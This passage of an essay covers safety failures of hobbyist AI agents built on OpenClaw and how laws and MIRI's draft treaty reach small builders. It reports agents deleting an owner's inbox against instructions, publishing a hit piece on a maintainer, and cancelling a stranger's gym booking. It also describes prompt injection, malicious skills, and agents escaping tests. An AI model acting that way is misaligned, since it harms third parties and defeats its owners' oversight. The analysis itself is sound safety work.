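- **Credentials.** The owner's computer stores the passwords and access tokens for whatever accounts he has connected.
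- **Skills.** These are folders of written instructions for particular jobs, many of them by strangers.

An owner can put together an OpenClaw agent without knowing how a language model works. One of the project's maintainers, known as Shadow, warned that OpenClaw is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely" if you can't use a command line.

### The instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, can certainly use a command line. On 23 February 2026 she posted that she had watched her OpenClaw agent delete her inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, which reproduces the post.

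Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains how the agent lost Yue's instruction to wait. She had asked it to look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The large inbox filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, so the software replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary left out her order to wait but kept the task of clearing out the inbox.

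Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě* reports that she had first tried the same setup on a test inbox, where it worked for weeks. But that inbox was small and never filled the context window, so the test could not reveal the fault.

The agent trashed or archived hundreds of Yue's emails, though some reports said it deleted everything. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* describes her screenshots, which show a plan to trash every email that was older than 15 February and not on a list of messages to keep. The story comes from her own posts, but she had no obvious reason to invent an episode that embarrassed her.

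Nobody attacked the agent, and its goal was the one Yue had given it. The main fault was in the set-up. The agent only needed to read her email and make suggestions, but it could also delete messages. A read-only password would have protected the inbox however badly the software summarised the conversation. The emergency stop was also easy to miss. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop". Her longer orders apparently reached the model as part of the conversation.

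Yue called it a rookie mistake. Yudkowsky had argued in 2003 that rules could not replace a builder's understanding, but in this case even an expert needed a simple safeguard.

Chris Boyd, a software engineer, had a similar experience. Root.cz reports that after he connected his agent to iMessage, the agent sent more than 500 messages to him, his wife and various contacts.

### "You respond, dont ask me"

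Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human in the loop for new code, and he had set the task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

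The post was fairly persuasive. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then published, and later withdrew, an article about the affair containing quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh.

About a week after the attack, the agent's owner came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The owner had run the agent on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, and had given it its own accounts. These precautions kept the owner's personal data safe but didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent needed only its blog and GitHub account for the attack.

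The owner had also given up any chance to review what the agent published. When it reported other people's comments, the owner usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The owner claims not to have seen the attack before it appeared, but kept the agent running for six days afterwards. The soul file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down if it was right and not to be an asshole. The last instruction was as ineffective as Yue's order to wait. Because the agent could edit the file, the owner did not know when some of the lines were added.

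It is unclear whether the agent acted alone. Shambaugh puts the chance that it did at 75 percent, with 20 percent for an owner who ordered or approved the attack and 5 percent for a human posing as an agent. The agent worked for 59 hours without a break and produced long posts faster than a person could have written them, which suggests that it acted alone. It also posted an apology and attacked nobody else, which a troll would be less likely to do. But the owner is anonymous, could have invented the soul file, and has good reason to blame the agent. 404 Media was more sceptical about such agents in general, and pointed out that Moltbook, a social network meant for them, was full of people pretending to be bots.

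Shambaugh's odds are a reasonable guess, though he has a stake in the matter. If he is right, the post was the model's own conduct, encouraged by its configuration. If the owner ordered it, the owner was using a new tool for harassment. Full records of the agent's activity might have settled the question, but only its actions on GitHub are public.

### A place in a gym class

The clearest example of a model's own conduct came in August, when an Australian named Andrew, who works for an AI company, asked his OpenClaw agent to book a popular morning class at his gym. According to it-daily's *Autonomous Hack Targets Gym Booking*, the agent found that the gym's API, the interface programs use to make bookings, accepted dates weeks or months beyond the website's limit.

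Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent found that the API did not check whose reservation a customer was cancelling, so it tried cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list. In a message quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the agent called this a test, reported that it "actually went through", and told Andrew he was now third.

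Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and had not asked the agent to remove anyone. He had not been careless with permissions as Yue had been, because an agent that books classes needs access to the booking system. The gym should have prevented one customer from cancelling another's booking, but it didn't. Even if an owner limits an agent to his own account, somebody else's software can still give it access to everyone else's.

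### Strangers, open doors and poisoned skills

Attackers can also cause failures through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the owner's passwords. The model receives the owner's instructions and the attacker's as text in the same conversation and may follow either. OpenClaw's *Security* page warns that this can happen even if only the owner can message the agent, because the agent also reads web pages, emails and attachments.

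A researcher at the security company HiddenLayer called OpenClaw a prime example of a dangerous combination: it can access private data, read material from strangers, and send messages to the outside world. Removing any one of the three makes stealing data much harder. For example, an agent that summarises untrusted web pages but cannot access private files has little to leak.

TechBullion's *OpenClaw Has 230,000 GitHub Stars and a Security Problem* reports that researchers scanning the internet found more than 30,000 OpenClaw installations with no authentication, some connected to email, payment systems and code. It also reports that an audit of ClawHub, the public catalogue of skills, found 824 malicious ones, about a fifth of the total. Some stole credentials, and others used the owner's computer to mine cryptocurrency.

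The article also promotes a paid hosting service, which benefits if running OpenClaw at home looks dangerous, so its figures deserve some caution. It compares an outdated version to a computer that anyone on the internet could control. This overstates the flaw, which the article itself describes as "one-click", meaning that the victim has to open something first. But the problem with skills is real. Cisco's security researchers tested one skill and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge.

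These cases involve both outside attacks and misconfiguration. According to the documentation of May 2026, the gateway by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on and requires a password or token. An installation open to the whole internet was therefore probably an old version or one whose owner had changed the settings. But an owner who has kept the default settings can still install a malicious skill because its description looks useful.

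### A checklist for the home builder

The advice now on offer is more practical than anything Armstrong's friend received. Most of it comes from the project's own security pages. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software, released a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. OWASP describes it as the work of more than 100 experts and intends it to help organisations, so a hobbyist has to translate. The three principles published with the Singapore Consensus, about limited access, traceable identity and auditing, cover much of the same ground. For a person running an agent at home, the advice comes to this:

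- **Give it a separate machine and separate accounts.** A spare computer or a virtual machine limits what a mistake or an attacker can reach. The agent should have its own email address and browser profile, and should not be signed in to the owner's password manager.
- **Give it as little access as the job needs.** OpenClaw advises starting with the smallest access that works and widening it later. Its suggested starting settings let the agent handle messages but stop it running commands, changing files outside its workspace or scheduling jobs.
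- **Let a weaker agent read the dangerous material.** An agent without tools can summarise a strange web page and pass the summary to the main agent. A hidden instruction might survive in the summary, but it has a harder route.
- **Enforce approval with permissions.** The software should refuse to carry out an irreversible action until the owner agrees, whatever the model remembers of his instructions.
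- **Cap the spending.** The owner usually pays for each call to the model. If a faulty job runs every five minutes at 20 cents a time, it costs about $58 a day and over $800 during a two-week holiday. A hard limit of $20 would stop it after about eight hours. A post by Willison (2026) on 3 October is entitled "We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything".
- **Keep logs where the agent cannot change them.** Logs don't prevent an accident, but they show what happened and who ordered it. OpenClaw stores its transcripts on the same computer, where any program with access to the files can read them, so a second copy elsewhere is worth having.
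- **Install updates.** Version 2026.1.29 closed the one-click flaw. GitLab also lists a flaw in the approval system, which checked a command before the computer had expanded the shorthand in it, and another that let a skill write files outside its own folder.
- **Vet the add-ons.** Plugins run inside the gateway with the same powers. The project recommends installing only exact, named versions from trusted sources and reading the code first, which a beginner cannot do. His best version of this rule is to install very few.

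Few of these measures protect outsiders. Running the agent on a separate machine did not protect Shambaugh. Companies also offer stricter controls. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, for example, blocks an OpenClaw agent from contacting any site that is not on an approved list unless the owner allows it. But limiting which sites an agent may visit does not limit what it may do on them, and NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) lists GitHub among the sites allowed by default. MJ Rathbun did all its work through GitHub, including publishing its blog.

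The project's advice on models is harder to judge, because it makes owners safer but increases the risk their agents pose to other people. It tells owners to use the newest and strongest model available for any agent with tools, because weaker ones are easier to trick. That is a sensible defense against prompt injection, which nobody has solved. OpenClaw Playbook's *OpenClaw Security*, an unofficial guide, reports that the project's own threat model still rates the remaining risk from instructions hidden in web pages as high. But a stronger model is also better at finding security flaws in other people's software. Andrew's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model when Anthropic released it six months earlier, and a weaker one might never have noticed that it could cancel a stranger's booking.

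### How much does approval help?

By default, an OpenClaw agent can run commands on its owner's computer without asking. The project describes this as a deliberate convenience for people who trust their own assistant. The owner can instead require approval for every command, or for every command not on a list.

The agent cannot easily undo this, because its tool for changing its own configuration blocks changes to the approval settings. This is a much firmer safeguard than an instruction in the chat, though an agent with unrestricted command-line access on the same computer could presumably edit the settings file directly. Approval therefore works best together with the separate machine.

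It also depends on the owner reading what he approves. Suppose an agent takes 100 irreversible actions, such as sending an email or permanently deleting a file, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. If the owner catches 80 percent of the errors when the software asks for his approval, each action's risk falls to 0.2 percent and the overall risk to 18 percent. If he clicks "yes" while doing something else and catches only 20 percent, the overall risk is still 55 percent.

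He could also reduce the number of irreversible actions. The agent could archive messages instead of deleting them, and save drafts instead of sending them. If only 10 actions out of the 100 remain irreversible, the chances of at least one irreversible error are:

| Approval | 100 irreversible actions | 10 irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 10% |
| Careless, catching 20% of errors | 55% | 8% |
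| Careful, catching 80% of errors | 18% | 2% |

Ten irreversible actions without approval are safer than a hundred with careful approval. Ten are also easier to check properly, since few people will read the hundredth request as closely as the first.

Careless approval lowers the risk of each action by a fifth, but it can raise the total risk if the owner feels protected and lets the agent's number of actions grow by more than 25 percent.

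Real errors are often linked. Yue's agent lost one instruction, and hundreds of wrong actions followed. When errors come in batches like this, the chance of having any is lower than the example suggests, but each batch does more damage. That makes a request for approval more valuable, because a single refusal at the start would have prevented all the wrong actions.

### Who follows the advice?

Nobody seems to have published a survey of how many owners use a separate machine, turn on approvals or check their agent's skills. The scan that found 30,000 open installations shows that many owners got a basic setting wrong, but it doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows the total number of installations. GitHub stars don't help estimate that total, since some people star projects without installing them and others do the reverse.

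The default settings are probably the best guide, because many people never change them. By default, OpenClaw runs commands without approval, and its sandbox, a walled-off space for running them, is off. OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, made installation quicker and easier but still left the sandbox off. So the software now reaches more of the people Shadow had warned away, and they have to find the safeguards themselves.

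In March 2026 Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw on office computers at state enterprises and government agencies. TechBullion reports that Meta banned it from work devices within a week of Yue's post. Employers can enforce such rules because they control the machines, but home users set their own rules and decide whether to follow them.

Even so, "don't" is better advice for these owners than it was for Armstrong's friend. When the harm is to the builder's own property, it hardly matters whether other people would build agents anyway. If Yue had kept the agent away from her inbox, nobody else would have connected one to it. The total damage is also the sum of what each owner's agent does, so if a thousand people run careless agents, persuading a hundred to stop removes about a tenth of it. The danger doesn't add up this way when a thousand amateurs could each cause the same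 disaster.

The advice can also be narrower than "don't build it." Yue could have kept her agent without letting it delete anything. MJ Rathbun's owner could have let the agent write code without giving it the blog password. He would have given up little by withholding the password and needed no special skill to do it, so he is more likely to accept that advice than advice to give up the whole project.

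### When the builder makes something more capable

Everything on the checklist limits what an agent can reach. The checklist rests on the assumptions that somebody else made the model, that its abilities are roughly known, and that the owner can recognise a bad action when the software shows it to him. A builder who improves the system undermines all three. He might retrain an open-weight model to plan over longer periods, or connect dozens of agents and let them rewrite one another's instructions. Even if he does this on a separate machine, with full logs and a spending cap, he may know less about what the result will do than he did when he started.

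Requiring the owner's approval also protects less when an agent rewrites its own code. An owner can tell that deleting his whole inbox is wrong, but he may not be able to tell whether 400 lines of code his agent has written to improve itself are harmless, and the agent may write them faster than he can read. Yudkowsky's counter from 2001, which stops a program after too many unchecked changes, would help here more than anything on the current list. A builder can also make the soul file read-only, so that only he can change the agent's instructions, but neither measure would help him judge whether a particular change is safe.

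A system that can look for ways out is also harder to contain. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into Hugging Face, even though OpenAI had far more security expertise than any hobbyist.

Once a builder publishes an agent, his own precautions no longer cover every copy. Even perfect security on Steinberger's own computer would have protected only him, while his choice of default settings for OpenClaw affected everyone who installed it. A hobbyist who shares a more capable agent also has to choose its default settings. Like Leahy in June 2019, he is deciding whether to release something he may not have tested properly, but his system, unlike Leahy's, can act.

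## Laws and draft treaties: does restraint reach small builders?

Advice works only if a builder chooses to take it, but a law can penalise him if he doesn't, and governments can use a treaty to try to stop builders in other countries from taking his place. Bill Hibbard asked for such a law in 2003, when none existed. Several exist now, but legislators wrote them with companies like OpenAI and Google in mind, and they barely affect someone like Armstrong's friend.

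### Whom the laws cover

Most of these laws sort developers by how much computation they use to train a model, counted in operations. An operation is roughly one addition or multiplication.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The maker must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Below that threshold, a maker who releases the weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from most of the paperwork, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes another company's model generally takes on a maker's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

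California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Only the developer's own computation counts, so a hobbyist who downloads a giant model and retrains it slightly does not become a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

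New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds and exempts universities, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Companies that only use, host or build on other people's models do not count as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as closely tracking the other two laws. SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit for developers above the $500 million threshold, starting in 2028. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

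To see how far these lines are from an independent builder, suppose he owns 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip widely used to train AI. They would have cost him about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculates that 16 H100s running at half their top speed perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days. The other times follow from that:

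| Rule | Threshold in operations | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft: training needs approval | 10^22 | 1 week |
| MIRI's draft: training is illegal | 10^24 | 2 years |
| EU AI Act: systemic-risk duties | 10^25 | 20 years |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | 200 years |

He could rent more chips and finish sooner, but at $2 an hour for each H100, 10^26 operations would cost about $56 million.

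None of these laws forbids building AGI. A company that crosses every threshold may continue if it publishes its plans, follows them, reports its accidents and, in Illinois, pays an auditor. A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "a very light-touch approach". The laws amount to compulsory harm reduction for large companies. They require neither restraint nor harm reduction from small builders, although ordinary laws against hacking, fraud and negligence still apply if a small builder hurts somebody.

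### Why legislators spared small developers

California explained in SB 53's opening findings that it wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That is sensible, because a two-person project cannot afford an auditor or a compliance lawyer, and nearly everything such projects make is harmless. Forcing an unskilled builder to publish a risk plan would also achieve little, because he doesn't know what belongs in one.

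But according to the same findings, smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and the state may then need another law.

The exemption is flawed because computation is only an indirect measure of danger, and it becomes less reliable every year. As methods improve, developers get the same abilities from less computation. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

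California's process for updating its law could make this worse. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year how to change the definition of "frontier model" so that it applies to models at the frontier. If the largest models keep growing, the threshold will probably rise with them, although a model just below the old threshold will be no safer than before.

The laws do reach some small builders through their suppliers. An OpenClaw owner who connects his agent to Claude is using a model from a company with duties under SB 53, and he benefits from the company's testing without needing any skill. He can avoid this indirect regulation by downloading an open-weight model. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both capable models from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and far below the American ones.

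### MIRI changes its mind about treaties

In 2010 the Singularity Institute thought a restrictive global treaty would be very difficult to enforce, because the benefits of AI and the advantage it would give over competitors were so large. It put its effort into Friendly AI instead. In November 2025 the same organisation, by then called MIRI, published the full text of such a treaty.

SIAI's view of how people would build AI had changed. In 2010 it suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" that called for new insight. By 2025 the leading models needed thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, unlike insights. The chips also come from very few places. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

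MIRI had also lost confidence in the alternative. It now thinks AI companies are not on track to learn how to align a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, before they build one.

The obstacle it named in 2010 is still there. The draft admits that no government is ready to sign it. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up.

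The replacement problem also applies to nations. A treaty is meant to lower *r*, the replacement chance, for everyone at once, so it achieves little until nearly every country that could build a superintelligence has joined.

### What the treaty would forbid

The United States and China would lead the coalition and try to bring in everyone else. Its members would accept three kinds of limit:

- **Training.** Training a model with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to hand over his code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10^22 he could do as he liked. Further training of models that already exist would have a stricter ceiling of 10^23.
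- **Chips.** Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility within 120 days. Owners of smaller clusters that exceed the limit might have to move their chips to a data centre and use them remotely.
- **Research.** The treaty would restrict work that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, that lets people train it on scattered small clusters, or that produces better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the work on the prohibited list. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

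By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and many of them had public weights. MIRI accepts that nobody can stop people from using the public ones, and hopes only to prevent large changes to them.

Inspectors would check chips with cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and visits. They could also rerun a sample of the computations an owner had declared to check that the declaration was accurate. Governments would track new chips from the factory onwards.

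Research is harder to check, so the draft relies on monitoring researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers went to work, and put auditors inside some organisations. Whistleblowers would get protection and perhaps money. The draft describes this as feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But it also estimates that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Most independent builders belong to this larger group.

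### Enforcement, liberty and power

MIRI answers many objections in the draft itself, and some of its answers are better than others.

MIRI's draft treaty makes a strong case for enforcement against large projects. A data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. According to the draft, it is uncertain whether 1,000 chips could be found, and clusters below 100 would be quite difficult to find, yet its limit is 16 chips. A hidden cluster of 160 H100s could reach 10^24 operations, which the treaty would make illegal, in about ten weeks. The chips would cost $5 million at 2025 prices, which is too much for a hobbyist but not for a start-up with a rich backer. MIRI is relying on sales records and informers to find clusters that satellites would miss.

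The research ban poses the main threat to liberty. It would outlaw some teaching and publishing, and governments would monitor people who had done nothing wrong. MIRI's precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether this violates the right to free speech. The government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to print an article on the hydrogen bomb, before the Supreme Court could decide.

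The draft also assumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. A well-meaning builder could not defend himself by explaining his intentions.

MIRI says it dislikes restricting research, but argues that if methods keep improving, people will need fewer and fewer chips to build something dangerous, until governments would have to monitor home computers. MIRI doubts that they could and thinks it would be wrong to try, so it would restrict thousands of researchers now to avoid monitoring everyone later. I find that persuasive if the danger is as great as MIRI believes, but the same argument makes a temporary emergency measure hard to end. Under the draft, the halt could last for decades.

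Critics of centralised power could easily object to the governing council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The head of its technical body could tighten the limits immediately and keep them tightened for thirty days without the council's approval. MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it.

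That reply fits poorly with the rest of MIRI's argument, because MIRI doesn't expect the companies to align a superintelligence. If they fail, nobody will control it, so the case for the treaty depends on preventing extinction rather than tyranny. A reader who thinks extinction is unlikely has much more reason to worry about giving two governments this much control over computing.

### What a small builder can train

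For now, a small builder cannot train a model close to the best ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2022 and training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in 2025. On 16 H100s, GPT-4 would take 40 years to train and Grok 4 would take 1,000. But because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, a small builder can get last year's abilities without training anything.

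Old models also become cheap to reproduce. The two students who copied GPT-2 in 2019 used free Google computing worth about $50,000. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, trained a model of the same size in a day for $672, and by early 2026 he could match GPT-2's performance for less than $100. Between 2019 and 2024, the cost fell by a factor of about 2.4 a year, partly because chips became cheaper and faster and partly because software improved.

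Software matters more for the legal thresholds, which count operations and ignore what they cost. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the number of years it takes to fall a hundredfold is

ln 100 / ln *g*

MIRI uses a figure of 3 for *g*. Other estimates are nearer 6, and the highest are around 60. Suppose a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today turned out to be dangerous. A hundredfold efficiency gain would reduce the requirement to 10^24 operations, which 16 H100s could perform in two years. A second hundredfold gain would reduce the time to a week.

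| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10^24 is enough | Years until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The estimates vary so much partly because they measure different things. Once one team has reached some level of ability, later teams can copy the methods it had to discover and train on its model's answers, so the cost of catching up falls faster than the cost of leading. Results also depend on which tests define "the same ability", because a small model trained for a particular test may match a large one only on that test.

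The table assumes that the gains continue at a steady rate and work as well on a small cluster as in a huge data centre, and that the builder can get the methods and data. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Some improvements help only very large models, and companies keep many of their methods secret. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

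Efficiency gains would weaken MIRI's chip limit as well. If efficiency tripled each year, one H100 could do the work of 16 after two and a half years. If it grew 60-fold each year, that would take about eight months. MIRI's research ban is meant to stop these gains, and without it the other limits would soon need to be much lower.

### If many people could build it

In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) considered what would happen if a very large number of people could build unsafe AGI before anyone could build safe AGI. She thought this scenario was most likely if unsafe AGI is much easier to build, progress depends more on software than on hardware, individuals' computing power grows quickly, and organisations cannot keep their software secret.

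The record supports some of these conditions. Leahy and the two students showed how soon small teams can copy a large laboratory's work, which is the pattern Bergal started from. Her condition about hardware looks weaker, since the leading models still need enormous data centres. She also described a variant in which the first AGI is safe but can't protect the world from the unsafe ones that follow, so even a careful project that won the race would not have solved the problem.

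Advice does very little in such a world, as with the thousand amateurs of 2010. Even a warning that stopped 99.9 percent of 30,000 builders would leave 30. Bergal instead suggests changing the conditions, for example through much better security at the organisations that make the discoveries.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that something like this will happen through a new kind of AI. He reasons from the human brain, whose outer layer, the cortex, has a fairly uniform structure. He thinks the cortex runs one general learning method, simple enough for our genes to specify. Nobody knows how this method works, but he guesses that researchers who discovered it could train a human-level system from scratch on about one gaming graphics card. They might then need no more than 30 person-years of work to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. Tens of thousands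 of groups and individuals worldwide could afford to try.

If Byrnes is right, the thresholds are too high. He expects the new method to need a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest of that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, and a thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10^21. Even MIRI's draft would allow that much without approval.

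One objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes answers that people sometimes overlook simple ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases, and that mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize. These examples show that a long search can fail, but not that such a method exists. Researchers have also tried several alternatives to the transformer, and the best perform about as well as it does, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Byrnes's figure of one graphics card rests largely on his own views about what the brain computes.

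He also thinks language models will never reach superintelligence. That claim is harder to defend now because the models have improved so much since he wrote, but a cheaper method could exist whether or not they reach superintelligence first.

Byrnes wants AGI to arrive later but doubts that present campaigns will delay it much. They target language models, so researchers working on alternatives can agree with them and continue their own work. He thinks most of these researchers sincerely believe their approach is safer. He considers regulation of people who "play with toy models" and publish the results so unlikely that it is hardly worth discussing.

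MIRI's draft treaty does try to regulate small builders. It allows for restrictions on research into other kinds of AI, but says that such a project might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

Armstrong's friend is roughly in that position. He works on a gaming computer, so he would break no limit on chips or computation, and only the research ban could apply to him. The inspectors' methods suit organisations, but he works alone, with no colleagues to report him and no employer to audit. The ban might still slow him down. He may hesitate to commit a crime even if he would ignore a warning, and he would lose the published papers and code, which an unskilled builder needs much more than a brilliant one with an idea of his own.
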